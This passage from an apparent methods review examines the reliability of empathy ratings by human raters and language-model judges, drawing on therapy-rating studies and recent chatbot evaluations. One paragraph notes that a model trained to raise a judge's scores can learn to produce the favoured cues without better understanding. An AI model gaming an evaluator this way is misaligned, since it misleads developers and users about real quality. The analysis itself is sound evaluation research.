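$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 4 of 50 replies are dismissive and a judge passes all 50 as acceptable. The judge has missed every reply the developer wanted to find, and its kappa is zero, but its F1 for the acceptable replies is .96 because its precision is .92 and its recall is 1. Kumar and colleagues saw something similar in real data, where a convenient dividing point between low and high scores could give every question in the Perceived Empathy rubric a binary F1 of 100%.

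F1 can also understate agreement. Among Kumar and colleagues' experts, the average F1 was 63.9 on EPITOME and only 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, but weighted kappa was higher on Perceived Empathy (.60) than on EPITOME (.46). Perceived Empathy has seven scale points and EPITOME has three, so exact matches are much harder to get on Perceived Empathy.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the figures are compared on the same basis. Badawi and colleagues' consistency figures look better than Kumar and colleagues' kappas, but the consistency figures come from averages over 1,000 conversations. Badawi and colleagues' absolute-agreement figures look worse than the kappas mainly because the judges were lenient. A developer who reads only one of Badawi and colleagues' two sets of figures could therefore conclude either that the judges agreed with people better than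 Kumar and colleagues found or that they agreed less.

Real differences in agreement remain, and comparisons within a single study are the best guide to them because the judge and raters stay the same. In Kumar and colleagues' Lend an Ear results, changing only the question took kappa from .86 to .17. Results from She and colleagues suggest that the quality of the replies also matters. Their judge followed the crowdworkers' scores for DeepSeek's replies fairly well but could not distinguish among GPT-o3-pro's replies at all.

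The studies with the most favourable results also used the most varied material. Kumar and colleagues drew conversations from the top and bottom of the range, and Chen and colleagues balanced their sample across score levels. A developer choosing between two good versions of a chatbot is comparing replies that vary less, which lowers reliability. As a rough illustration, if we treat Kumar and colleagues' .60 as a reliability, the true variance is .60 and the error variance is .40. Halving the standard deviation of the true scores would reduce the true variance to .15 and, with the same error variance, the reliability to .15/(.15 + .40), or .27. This is close to the kappa of .23 for the ambiguous pairs in *HEART*, though those pairs were hard for other reasons as well.

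It is unclear whether model-written replies are harder to judge because models wrote them or only because they are so similar. The most direct test would be to have the same clinicians and judges score human and model replies to the same messages, and to report agreement separately for replies of equal quality. Badawi and colleagues have released scores for one human reply and nine model replies to each of 1,000 messages, so a first version would need no new ratings.

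## Experiments on the cues that raters respond to

Two raters may agree because both followed the client closely or because both like a warm voice, and the agreement figure is the same in either case. To find out which cues raters respond to, researchers have changed what raters are given or told, for example by removing the client's side of the conversation or saying that a machine wrote the reply, and checked whether the scores changed.

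### Ratings without the client

The scales of Truax and Carkhuff define empathy as a relation between what the helper says and what the client has said, so a rater who can't hear the client can't judge whether the reply fits. If Truax's raters had been scoring accuracy in 1966, they should have had to guess once the clients' words were erased. But their scores with and without those words correlated at .68, which Chinsky and Rappaport took as a sign that the raters had been responding to the therapist's way of talking.

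Truax's 1972 rejoinder did not end the dispute, and another of his studies from 1966 bears on it. *The Implications for Construct Validity and Rogerian Theory in Three Measures* (Langer, 1972) describes how raters in that study scored excerpts of group therapy that contained two therapist turns around one patient turn, two patient turns around one therapist turn, or a fixed length of time. All three kinds of excerpt seemed to measure the same thing, and scores from each predicted patients' improvement about equally well, with average correlations of .37 to .42. A defender of the scale can reply that the raters were responding to something that mattered to patients, whatever it should be called. But the result doesn't show that they were judging the therapist's accuracy, because Chinsky and Rappaport would also have expected the scores to depend little on how much of the patient the raters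 heard.

There are two better objections to their inference. One is that a listener can often work out from the reply what the client said. Someone who hears only "So you're missing him, and the people around you have stopped making room for that" can tell that the client has lost somebody and feels let down by others. The listener can't check the details, but a reply this specific is more likely than "I understand how you feel" to come from a helper who has been paying attention.

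The other is that style and accuracy may go together. Suppose the raters scored only accuracy when they could hear the client and only style when they couldn't. The two sets of scores would still correlate highly if the therapists with the best style were also the most accurate. With only five therapists, that could easily happen by chance.

### The York study

The replication by Rennie and colleagues, published in 1978 (though the journal's website now dates it 2012), had 64 counsellors, which makes luck of that kind much less likely. Forty-four were undergraduates on a counselling course, ten were graduate trainees, and ten were students from outside psychology. Nine paid volunteers served as their clients.

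Rennie and colleagues had an editor copy the counsellors' turns onto a second tape with three to five seconds between them. This removed a clue available to Truax's raters, who could tell how much of the conversation the therapist had taken up because Truax had kept the original proportion of therapist talk to total time. Rennie and colleagues also tried to keep raters from relying on their memory of the first tape. For half of the counsellors, the versions with and without the client came from the same half of a seven-minute interview. For the others, the two versions came from different halves, so the raters never heard the same words twice. The raters received the edited tape only after they had sent back the first one with their scores, and they were told to destroy any copies of those scores.

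| | Truax, same segments | York, same half | York, different halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reliability with the client | .76 | .65 | .65 |
| Joint reliability without the client | .66 | .69 | .69 |
| Highest correlation to expect between versions | .71 | .67 | .67 |
| Observed correlation between versions | .68 | .61 | .51 |

The York reliabilities cover all 64 counsellors, while each correlation covers 32. Agreement between pairs of raters averaged .32 with the client's words and .33 without them. This counts against the scale almost as much as the correlation between versions does. If the client's words had helped raters judge how well the counsellor understood, raters should have agreed less without them.

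The .51 for different halves is lower than the .61, but with 32 counsellors in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. The .51 shows that raters picked up something about a counsellor that persisted across both halves of the interview. That could be a manner of speaking, but it could also be empathy, since Rennie and colleagues assumed that a counsellor's true empathy would hardly vary over seven minutes.

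The same four people rated both versions, so each rater's stable tastes may have raised the correlations. If one rater liked soft voices, that preference would count as error when the researchers compared that rater with the other three, but it would raise the same counsellors' scores on both tapes. The "highest correlation to expect" is therefore not a strict limit. Giving each version to different raters would have avoided this problem.

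Erasing the client's speech had no significant effect on the counsellors' average score, but the raters' background had a large one. The pair who averaged 1.67 came from a community organisation in Guelph, Ontario, where they had learned a revision of Carkhuff's scale, while the pair who averaged 2.35 were York graduate students who had learned the scale itself. The two raters within each pair gave similar scores. Which group the raters came from accounted for 97.5% of the variance that Rennie and colleagues could attribute to the factors in their design.

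### What the York raters listened for

In the second part of the study, other coders classified each thing the counsellors said, and two graduate students classified the counsellors' tone of voice. An "expressive" voice sounds energetic and caring, while a "distorted" one is thin, weak or oddly pitched. Rennie and colleagues then correlated these codes with the four raters' average empathy scores.

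| Counsellor's style | Correlation with empathy score, client audible | Client erased |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitations to talk | .39 | .38 |
| Expressive voice | .32 | .34 |
| Usual voice | −.07 | −.21 |
| Closed questions | −.21 | −.26 |
| Interpretation and advice | −.24 | −.05 |
| Distorted voice | −.26 | −.08 |

Open invitations to talk were the strongest predictor in both versions. The category seems to have included reflections of feeling and requests for clarification as well as open questions. Rennie and colleagues suggest that such responses encourage clients to explore more widely, while closed questions narrow the conversation and advice makes clients adapt to the counsellor's point of view. The coders also agreed much more closely on open invitations (intraclass correlation .92) than the raters did on empathy.

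The pattern suggests that raters used much the same cues whether or not they could hear the client, but it does not show that they used only those cues. Together, the six codes had a multiple correlation of .56 with the empathy scores in each version, so they accounted for 31% of the variance, or about 24% after adjusting for the use of six predictors with 64 cases. The four raters' joint reliability was .65, so about 65% of the variance could be explained. Style as the coders measured it therefore accounts for between a third and a half of what the raters agreed about. The rest may reflect other features of style or accuracy.

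Advice is the only cue for which hearing the client may have changed the raters' standards. It counted against a counsellor when raters could hear the client (−.24) and made almost no difference when they could not (−.05). This would make sense if raters disliked advice mainly when it ignored what the client had just said, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

A different experiment gives firmer evidence that raters use the client's words. Avery, D'Augelli and Danish (1976), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Construct Validity of Empathic Understanding Ratings*, played experienced raters different amounts of an exchange made up of the client's statement, the therapist's response and the client's next response. The raters tended to score the therapist higher when they did not hear the client's first statement. Without it, they could not tell whether a pleasant response had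 misunderstood the client.

This is compatible with a high correlation between versions, because a change that affects all the scores equally does not alter the correlation. It fits less well with the unchanged averages at York. The length of the material may explain the difference. A listener can piece together the client's story from three and a half minutes of the counsellor's side, but much less easily from a single response.

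The York counsellors were also mostly beginners, and their average scores fell below Carkhuff's Level 3 with both groups of raters. Below Level 3, a listener can often identify the fault from the counsellor's words alone, such as a string of closed questions or a lecture. At Level 3 and above, raters must instead judge whether a fluent, attentive reply matches what the client meant. Few of the York counsellors gave replies that required this judgement, so the results may not apply well to skilled therapists, or to chatbots that rarely write an obviously bad reply.

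### Open questions in conversations written by models

*StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also points to open questions as a cue. Six language models wrote whole conversations in the style of motivational interviewing, each playing both therapist and client. Two experts with clinical psychology backgrounds rated 20 conversations per model from 1 to 5. LLaMA 3.1 and Phi-4 received the highest scores for empathy, 4.97 and 4.95, and 92% and 95% of their therapists' questions were open. GPT-5-Nano and OpenChat scored lower, and only 7% and 12% of their therapists' questions were open.

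Meng and colleagues conclude that open questions signal real interest in the client, and that the experts recognised this. Their data are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. They tested only six models, and even if open questions had nothing to do with empathy scores, the two models with the largest share of them, Phi-4 and LLaMA, would still get the two highest scores one time in 15. These two models also differed from the others in many other ways. They wrote far more questions than reflections, although the coding manual for motivational interviewing recommends at least two reflections for every question, and their reflections added the least to what the client had said. So either the experts did not share the manual's view of good practice, or they were responding to something these counts don't measure.

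The scores are also close to the maximum. Two experts each rated 20 conversations, so an average of 4.97 means that about 39 of the 40 scores were 5s. With so little variation, the study can't show whether a conversation with 95% open questions is better than one with 80%.

In one part of their study, Meng and colleagues removed the background story, the instructions about technique, or both, from GPT-5-Nano's conversations. Removing both raised the share of open questions from 7% to 23%. They report counts of words and techniques for these altered versions, but no expert ratings of empathy. Such ratings would have brought the study much closer to an experiment on the cue.

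The model judges' empathy scores in the study had almost no correlation with the experts' scores (.01 for GPT-5-Nano and .03 for GLM-5). The correlations were higher, at .43 and .54, for whether the conversation made progress. Scores near the ceiling explain part of this, since the judges gave GPT-5-Nano's conversations average empathy scores of 4.90 and 4.98. A judge may also be able to follow the course of a conversation from the text more easily than it can tell whether one speaker has understood the other.

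### A template that people like

Open questions can't be essential to a high score, because models score highly while asking hardly any. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people looking for support. Hired writers with a psychology background wrote 290 replies, and three language models generated 303. Other people then rated the replies without using a therapy scale. The human writers averaged 3.71 for empathy, and the models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply roughly 61% of the time.

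Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for what the replies had in common by labeling every phrase as one of ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing, giving advice or disclosing a similar experience. Depending on the model, 97% to 100% of replies contained a paraphrase, at least 90% contained validation, and at most 11% contained a question. None of the models' replies disclosed a personal experience, compared with 17% of the human replies.

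The models also used their tactics in much the same order. A typical reply may begin with sympathy. It then paraphrases the person's situation and validates their feelings, in either order and sometimes more than once. Next, the model gives advice and information, which it connects to the person's circumstances by paraphrasing further. It then offers more reassurance and perhaps more advice. This template fitted 83–90% of the models' replies and 40% of the hired writers'. In a second sample, with newer models and a thousand posts, it fitted 60–83% of the models' replies but only 6% of the replies by Reddit users, who mostly wrote about their own experiences.

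The template lets tactics repeat and change order, so it will fit a good deal of sensible supportive writing. It fitted 40% of the hired writers' replies, which suggests that people also drift towards it when asked to be supportive. But it doesn't fit everything, since it fitted only 6% of the Reddit users' replies.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template is one reason people rate models highly. That is plausible, but all three models both used the template and got high ratings, so the comparison can't separate the template's effect from that of whatever else the models do well. In a direct test, writers would express the same understanding of a post in two replies, one that follows the template and one that doesn't, and raters would score both. The results could well depend on who the raters are. The trained raters at York tended to score counsellors lower for giving advice,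 and nearly all of the models' replies in the first sample contained advice.

If raters reward the template, that would also help explain why scores cluster near the top of the scale in studies of model-written replies. When nearly every reply follows a well-liked pattern, a rater who responds to the pattern has little reason to score one reply higher than another.

### Length and labels

Researchers have long suspected that length affects empathy ratings. Rappaport and Chinsky argued in 1972 that empathy scores correlated more closely with the number of words a therapist spoke than with other measures of empathy. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that people may take a long message as a sign of effort or concern, and that models tend to write more than people do.

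In Gueorguieva and colleagues' data, length doesn't explain the models' higher ratings. The hired writers and GPT-4 Turbo both averaged 234 words, but GPT-4 Turbo scored higher. The highest-rated model, Qwen2.5, averaged only 166 words, partly because the researchers had set the models a 150-word limit. Longer replies may still score higher among replies by the same writer. Testing this would require lengthening and shortening the same reply without changing how much understanding it shows, and there seems to be no published experiment of that kind on empathy ratings.

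Experiments on labels are easier to interpret because the text need not change. Researchers show people a reply and tell some of them that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in 2024 that the AI label lowered ratings, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two further studies from 2025, by Ovsyannikova and colleagues and by Rubin and colleagues, with the same result. The label works against the advantage that models have when people judge the text itself. In a recent review of that advantage, all 19 effects favoured the AI's replies, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

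A rater who gives the same words a lower score because of their source is not rating expressed empathy. Studies that compare people with models therefore need to hide the source, as *HEART* did. Even then, raters who have read many chatbot replies may recognise the template and infer that a model wrote the reply.

### An erasure test for model judges

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent of Truax's experiment for model judges. It would be cheap to run and would show whether a judge's empathy score depends on the person the reply is meant for.

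Some developers' prompts already give the judge both the user's message and the reply. The judge in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) scores counselling replies from 1 to 5 using a template with a separate slot for each. This follows the usual understanding of the task, which *Scoring with Large Language Models* (2024) defines as rating a response in the context of what the speaker said. Other prompts put less weight on the context. *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a study of how models explain medical diagnoses, instructed its judge to read the model's response and rate its affective empathy. Replies to patients with pancreatic cancer scored higher than replies to patients with obesity. The cancer replies may have been warmer, or the judge may have reacted to the severity of the illness they mentioned. A test that changed the patient's message but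 kept the reply the same would help to distinguish these explanations.

The simplest version of the test leaves the message slot empty. The judge would score every reply once with its message and once without, in separate sessions, so that the first score could not influence the second as it might with a human rater. If the two sets of scores correlated almost perfectly, the message would have contributed little to the ranking. But a reply to a blank message is unnatural to judge, and the judge may infer the missing message from the reply, as a human listener can.

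Swapping the messages is more informative. The new message has to resemble the original, because any competent judge will notice a condolence in answer to a question about exam stress. Suppose the questioning reply to the bereaved person, which begins "So you're missing him", instead follows this message: "My dad died in March. He made my childhood a misery and I'm mostly relieved, but people at work keep hugging me." The reply is now wrong about both the father and the colleagues, although its tone and wording are unchanged. A judge that checks for understanding should score it much lower. The sympathetic reply should lose less, because its general remarks about grief were never closely tied to the original message.

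Some simple algebra turns the drop into an estimate of what the judge relies on. Suppose that a judge's score is a weighted average of the reply's style and its fit with the message:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{style} + (1 - w) \times \text{fit}$$

Swapping the message keeps the reply's style the same but lowers its fit by some amount $D$, so the score should fall by $(1-w)D$. To find $D$, people would read both versions and rate only how well the reply fits the message. In an invented example, they give 4.0 to the original pairs and 1.5 to the swapped ones, so $D$ is 2.5. If the judge's average empathy score falls from 4.2 to 3.7, then $1 - w$ is 0.5/2.5, or .20, and four-fifths of the weight is on style. Real judges won't follow this formula exactly, and a judge that uses only the top of the scale will seem to put less weight on fit than it does. The estimate can still be used to compare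 judges fairly with each other, or with human raters who score the same swapped pairs for empathy.

Developers could do this with existing replies, by pairing each reply in the collection that Badawi and colleagues released with a similar message from another person. This would produce thousands of swapped pairs. People would have to check a sample of them, since a vague reply may fit its new message as well as the original.

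### When a cue is a legitimate sign of empathy

A judge can sometimes ignore the message and still score the reply correctly. A rater can score EPITOME's emotional reactions from the reply alone but needs the message to score its interpretations, so erasing the message should leave the first score largely unchanged and make the second much less certain. The same distinction applies to therapists' manner. *Attunement as the Core of Therapist-Expressed Empathy* examined empathy in relation to attunement, tentativeness and the exploration of meaning. A listener can hear tentativeness ("I wonder if...") in the therapist's words alone, but attunement exists only in relation to a client. Truax's scale combined tone of voice and accuracy in one number, so his critics were right that raters responded to style, but he had asked them to score some of that style.

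When a rubric does ask for understanding, a style cue can still be useful evidence if it tends to accompany understanding in the replies being rated. Among human helpers it often does, because paraphrasing a stranger's trouble takes attention, and writing 200 words about it takes time that an indifferent person would probably not spend. A language model can do both without that effort. When at least 97% of a model's replies contain a paraphrase, its presence can't help a rater tell which replies show understanding. The rater has to check whether the paraphrase fits the person's message.

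Open questions are a harder case because they can help the helper understand the person. Rogers's facilitator found the word "disappointed" by offering guesses and letting the man correct them, and an open question gives a person the same chance to say what the helper has missed. A rater therefore has some reason to reward "What are your days at work like?" But the question doesn't show that the helper has understood anything, and its value depends on what the helper does with the answer. A chatbot that ended every reply with "How does that make you feel?" would get the same credit without using what people told it.

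The AI label biases ratings of expressed empathy, because it changes the score without changing what the helper expressed. Raters can fairly consider the label when they rate received empathy, because someone who feels less understood after learning that a machine wrote the reply is accurately reporting their own experience. Rogers would have expected this reaction, since he required the helper to be genuine.

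Training a model to raise a judge's scores makes all of these cues less trustworthy, because the model can learn to produce them without getting better at understanding the message. The judge might still agree closely with human raters if both give high scores to the same phrases.

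## How the length and level of the rated unit change the result

Truax's raters listened to minutes of talk, but people used their scores to learn about therapists. Raters can agree closely about a short excerpt even if it doesn't represent the rest of the session. A reliability figure therefore means little without knowing the unit of analysis (the stretch of material that got one score) and what the score is meant to represent.

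### How much of a session a rater needs

Early empathy researchers mostly used samples a few minutes long. Stoffman (1972), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Accurate Empathy and the Success of Psychotherapy*, describes one study in which Truax used 384 two-minute samples from the middle third of sessions, and another in which he took four minutes from every fifth interview. Her own raters scored four-minute samples from the second, fourth and eighth interviews of 22 clients.

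Before the main ratings, Stoffman tested her four raters on ten practice samples and hoped for a correlation of at least .70 between every pair. Three of the raters correlated between .44 and .48 with each other, while the fourth correlated between .00 and .13 with the rest. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from one person, though ten samples are too few to be sure. Stoffman also suspected range restriction, because her therapists were all graduate students. Of the 66 final scores on Carkhuff's five-level scale, only seven reached Level 4 and none reached Level 5.

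The result may also depend on which interview the sample comes from. Stoffman cites Rogers's observation that, in work with people diagnosed with schizophrenia, therapists' empathy and regard fluctuate considerably until about the eighth interview and then settle. Two of the three samples she used for each client came from before that point.

Kiesler, Mathieu and Klein studied the length and location of segments in the mid-1960s. Karl and Abeles (1969), in *Psychotherapy process as a function of the time segment sampled*, divided the therapy hours of 25 women students into five ten-minute segments and counted how often certain kinds of content occurred in each. In a thesis on 25 women clients, Karl reports a marked tendency for some content to cluster in particular parts of the hour, and suggests that researchers sample the part known to contain what they are studying. This is a good way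 to find examples, but it can misrepresent the hour as a whole. Raters who heard only the most emotional ten minutes would learn how the therapist handles strong feelings but nothing about the other forty minutes.

*Generalizing From Segments to Sessions* (Friedlander, Ellis and colleagues, 1988) reports three studies of individual and family counselling. Where a segment started made little difference, so the effect of location probably depends on what raters are coding. The researchers also concluded that no segment, whatever its size, can represent a whole session when sessions are studied individually. When many interviews are pooled, even fairly small segments are enough, because the unrepresentative moments average out. A researcher could therefore compare two schools of therapy using short samples from many sessions, but could not use one of those samples to grade the session it came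 from.

*How much of a psychotherapy session must be viewed* (Lewin and Berman, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on empathy. Observers watched 48 therapists for one, five or fifteen minutes or for a full session, and rated empathy, therapeutic alliance and other qualities. Ratings of the segments generally correlated only modestly with ratings of the full session. Longer segments reliably improved the match for alliance but not for empathy, and more confident observers gave ratings no closer to the full-session ratings.

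Surprisingly, fifteen minutes of a session predicted ratings of the whole session no better than one minute did. One possible reason is that the full-session ratings were themselves imperfect. If observers disagree about what counts as empathic, showing them more of the therapist won't make their scores agree. Or people may form an impression in the first minute and revise it little.

*How Much of a Therapy Session Must be Viewed* (Lewin, 2019), an earlier thesis also based on 48 therapists, found that observers could rate brief clips reliably, but those ratings did not predict ratings of longer stretches. Observers can agree about a clip that does not represent the whole session. For example, they may all correctly see that a therapist was attentive for one minute, even if the therapist spent most of the session giving advice. A smaller extrapolation works better, at least for alliance.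 *How Long Is Long Enough to Judge Therapeutic Alliance in Psychotherapy* (Lewin and Berman, 2018) found that ratings from five-minute segments substantially predicted ratings from ten-minute ones.

Researchers still differ widely in how much of a session they rate. *Observer Ratings* reports that trained raters typically score two to fifteen minutes. Coders in *Feasibility pilot of a novel coaching intervention to optimize cannabis use* gave one global empathy score to a random 20-minute segment of each selected session, while those in *Rate My Therapist* scored whole sessions with an earlier version of the same instrument. All of these studies report "therapist empathy", but Lewin and Berman's results give little reason to treat the studies' scores as interchangeable.

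### Utterances and sessions

Raters can score a whole session by coding every utterance and adding up the codes, rather than by giving an overall impression. Gumz, Neubauer and colleagues (2017) did this in *A bottom-up approach to assess verbal therapeutic techniques*, using the Psychodynamic Interventions List, a set of 37 categories for what therapists say. Three raters scored 8,717 utterances from 38 sessions, rating from 0 to 5 how well each category applied. Gumz and colleagues then calculated each category's share of everything the therapist said in each session.

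The average single-rater ICC was .68 for utterances and .80 for sessions. A session had about 230 utterances, so a rater who missed a validating remark in one place and wrongly counted one in another could still get the right total.

| What the therapist does | Utterances | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Explores | .87 | .90 |
| Repeats, paraphrases or summarises | .70 | .80 |
| Expresses emotional sympathy | .51 | .69 |
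| Validates | .58 | .68 |
| Encourages a view or impulse | .27 | .30 |
| Adds new meaning | .69 | .43 |

Agreement about adding new meaning was lower for session totals than for single utterances. Adding up utterances cancels random errors but not a rater's general tendency to see new meaning more or less often. Suppose one rater finds new meaning in 25% of what therapists say and another in 15%. They can still agree on most utterances, because many cases are clear, but their session totals will always be ten points apart. The standard deviation between sessions in this study was only about five points. Gumz and colleagues used an absolute-agreement ICC, which counts such a gap between raters as error. Their summary does not report rater severity separately, so this explanation is an inference. Low variation between sessions is a less likely explanation, because they flagged categories that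 varied unusually little and this was not among them.

Two choices probably raised the session figures. For each patient, Gumz and colleagues picked one session the patient had experienced as especially friendly and one as especially unfriendly, so the sessions differed more than randomly chosen ones would have. They also left out empathy because they regarded it as a latent quality that raters have to infer. The .69 for emotional sympathy therefore reflects how well raters recognised expressions of sympathy, not whether the therapist had understood the patient.

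*Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction* measured empathy in single interventions. Two untrained students rated 694 interventions from 1 to 9 in random order, so they couldn't follow a session as it developed. Their averaged scores had an ICC of .58, and the researchers thought much higher agreement would be hard to reach with so little context. That is plausible, though at York the raters agreed no less when they heard nothing of the client. For part of their analysis, the researchers averaged the scores over each session, about 29 interventions at a time. These session averages were probably more reliable than the .58 suggests, except where one student consistently liked a therapist more than the other did.

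### Whether to add raters or material

A researcher who can collect four ratings per therapist could have four people rate the same segment or one person rate four segments. The Spearman-Brown formula can't determine which would give a more reliable score, because it deals with one source of error at a time. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed from the 1960s on, handles several together. It treats each score as one of many that the researcher might have obtained with another client, session, segment or rater, and estimates how much variance each of these contributes.

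For a study that wants to compare therapists, a simple version of the reliability is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c} + \dfrac{\sigma_s^2}{n_c n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma_g^2}{n_c n_s n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma_{tr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_c n_s n_g n_r}}$$

The variances are between therapists ($\sigma_t^2$), between one therapist's clients ($\sigma_c^2$), between sessions with one client ($\sigma_s^2$) and between segments of one session ($\sigma_g^2$). The variance from raters' individual preferences for particular therapists is $\sigma_{tr}^2$, and the remaining variance is $\sigma_e^2$. The $n$ terms are the numbers of clients per therapist, sessions per client, segments per session and raters per segment. Raters' general severity cancels out as long as the same raters score every therapist.

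In this invented example, the six variances are 0.30, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.30, in that order. They add up to 1.20, so one rater's score for one segment has a reliability of 0.30/1.20, or .25, as a measure of the therapist. Each of the other designs below uses four ratings per therapist.

| Design | Reliability as a measure of the therapist |
|---|---|
| One rater, one segment | .25 |
| Four raters, the same segment | .33 |
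| One rater, four segments of one session | .38 |
| One rater, four sessions with one client | .44 |
| One rater, four clients | .50 |
| Four raters, each scoring a different client | .57 |

With these variances, adding raters improves reliability the least. Even an unlimited number of raters listening to the same segment could not raise it above .38, because they would all be hearing the same client on the same day. The last design is the most reliable because it spreads the ratings over both clients and raters. It works only if each rater takes one client from every therapist, so that no therapist gets all the severe raters.

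If therapists instead varied little between sessions but raters disagreed a lot, the researcher should add more raters. In *Assessing mentalization in practice*, where raters scored whole sessions, the lowest reliability among the six skill areas rose from .64 with one rater to .78 with two and .84 with three. These gains apply to the score for that session and don't show how well the session represents the therapist. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that therapists' competence tends to vary between patients and between sessions.

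The reliability of the same data also depends on the question. If the researcher in the example wants to know how empathic the segment was, the differences between clients, sessions and segments no longer count as error, because they are part of what made this segment good or bad. The reliability of one rater's score is then 0.80/1.20, or .67, and with four raters it is .89. Lewin's observers may similarly have measured single minutes well but the whole hour poorly.

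### From one reply to a model's average

Developers face the same choice of unit. They may want to know whether one reply was empathic, whether a whole conversation was, or whether one model is more empathic than another. The last question is by far the easiest to answer reliably, because a developer can generate as many replies as the budget allows.

Suppose that one reply's score has a reliability of only .20 as a measure of the model. In other words, differences between models account for a fifth of the variance in scores, and the rest comes from differences between one model's replies and from errors in scoring. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 50 replies has a reliability of

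$$\frac{50 \times .20}{1 + 49 \times .20} = .93$$

An average over 50 replies can rank models well but is of little use for judging any one of those replies. If two models' true averages are one standard deviation apart, as measured across models, a random reply from the better model will outscore a random reply from the other only about 64% of the time. The average also can't reveal a rare failure. A model that scores 4.5 on 49 replies and 1 on the fiftieth averages 4.43, slightly better than a model that scores 4.4 every time, even though the reply that scored 1 may have told a bereaved person to get over it. Badawi and colleagues' high consistency figures came from averages over 1,000 conversations, so they also describe the ranking of models.

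The reliability of .93 also assumes that the replies are independent. Fifty replies from five ten-reply conversations are not independent, because a conversation that starts badly tends to continue badly. If the errors of replies in the same conversation correlate at .30, the reliability falls to .77. Developers therefore learn more about a model from many conversations than from a few long ones. To score whole conversations, they should also run each scenario several times, since one different reply near the beginning can change everything the user says afterwards.

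A judge's own taste is harder to average away. Suppose half of the .20 reflects how empathic the models are, and the other half reflects this particular judge's liking for some models' style. More replies reduce the remaining variance of .80 but leave the judge's taste where it was:

$$\frac{.10}{.10 + .10 + \frac{.80}{50}} = .46$$

A developer who repeats the test with the same judge will still get a reliability of .93 and may consider the ranking settled. Scores from judges with different preferences would show that the ranking depends on the judge, but judges from different companies may have similar preferences, as those in *HEART* seemed to.

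### Twenty-five models, scored both ways

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, makes a rare comparison of the two levels using the same replies. The study covered five traits, none of them empathy. The closest to empathy and regard is responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user and building rapport. The others are guardedness (a tendency to refuse or be cautious), deference (staying within the user's request and withholding judgement), boldness and verbosity.

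Each of the 25 models answered 20 prompts five times, which gave 2,500 replies. Each of three model judges rated all the replies except those from its own company's models. A group of 151 paid online raters gave 906 ratings of a subset of 300 replies. On single replies, the correlation between people and judges ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness. When Contreras averaged the scores for each model over the same 300 replies, the correlations ranged from .38 to .78.

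| Trait | Agreement between people, single replies | People and judges, single replies | People and judges, model averages | Reliability of people's average for a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .43 | .51 | .78 | .62 |
| Verbosity | .42 | .45 | .53 | .31 |
| Responsiveness | .18 | .42 | .62 | .47 |
| Boldness | .25 | .16 | .57 | .50 |
| Deference | .20 | .12 | .38 | .31 |

The first two columns of figures are ICCs. The third gives ordinary correlations, which are not affected by differences in raters' severity, so a little of the rise may come from the change of measure. Contreras gives both measures for single replies on deference and guardedness, and they differ by only .02 and .09 respectively.

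Agreement between individual human raters was even weaker than the first column shows, because that column describes the average of about three raters. A single rater's reliability was about .07 for responsiveness and .20 for guardedness. Most of these raters had practised on only two replies. One such rater's score for a single reply would give almost no information about its responsiveness.

Averaging only partly solved the problem of comparing models. The human averages were based on a median of 37 ratings per model, yet their reliability was between .31 and .62. This implies that a single rating had a reliability of only about .01 to .04 as a measure of the model, far below the .20 assumed above. A developer would therefore need roughly 200 ratings per model to reach a reliability of .90 for guardedness, and more than 700 for verbosity or deference. Even these estimates may be optimistic,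 because Contreras estimated reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves, and ratings of the same reply could fall into both. The halves would then agree partly because they covered the same replies, and that agreement would not show how the model would do on new ones.

The choice of replies also affects agreement between models' averages. When Contreras compared people's scores for the 300 replies with the judges' scores for all 2,500, the correlation fell from .78 to .63 for guardedness and from .38 to .25 for deference. The correlations for the other three traits barely changed. All these figures are uncertain because there were only 25 models; the 95% interval for the .63 correlation is .18 to .84.

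Two further results show that an average can be stable but wrong. The judges' average verbosity scores correlated at .87 with the number of words a model wrote, against .44 for people's scores, so the judges were close to counting words, and more replies would not have corrected this. The models also completed a questionnaire about themselves, answering each item 30 times. Their self-descriptions in the first 15 rounds correlated at .965 or more with those in the last 15, but at only .09 on average with people's ratings of their behaviour.

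All the models answered the same prompts, which makes the comparison fair, just as therapists can be compared fairly when they all see the same standardised patients, played by actors. But a model, like a therapist, may do well on the standard cases and less well on others. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* found only two studies that compared how competent therapists were with standardised patients and with real ones, and both indicated a weak association between the two. A developer who always tests empathy with the same 20 messages cannot tell how much the ranking depends on those messages.

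### Why regard may need a longer unit

A rater can often judge empathy from one exchange by comparing the reply with the message. Some empathy takes longer to show, as when Rogers's facilitator needed three guesses to reach "disappointed", but the rater can still judge each reply. Unconditional regard depends on how little the helper's warmth varies, so a rater cannot judge it from a single reply.

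In a hypothetical example, a person tells two chatbots the same four personal facts, the last of which is shameful. A rater scores the warmth of one chatbot's replies as 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the other's as 5, 5, 5 and 1. Both average 4, so they have the same level of regard. But the second chatbot's reply to the shameful fact was much less warm than its earlier ones, and a rater who saw only one of the first three replies from each chatbot would have preferred the second.

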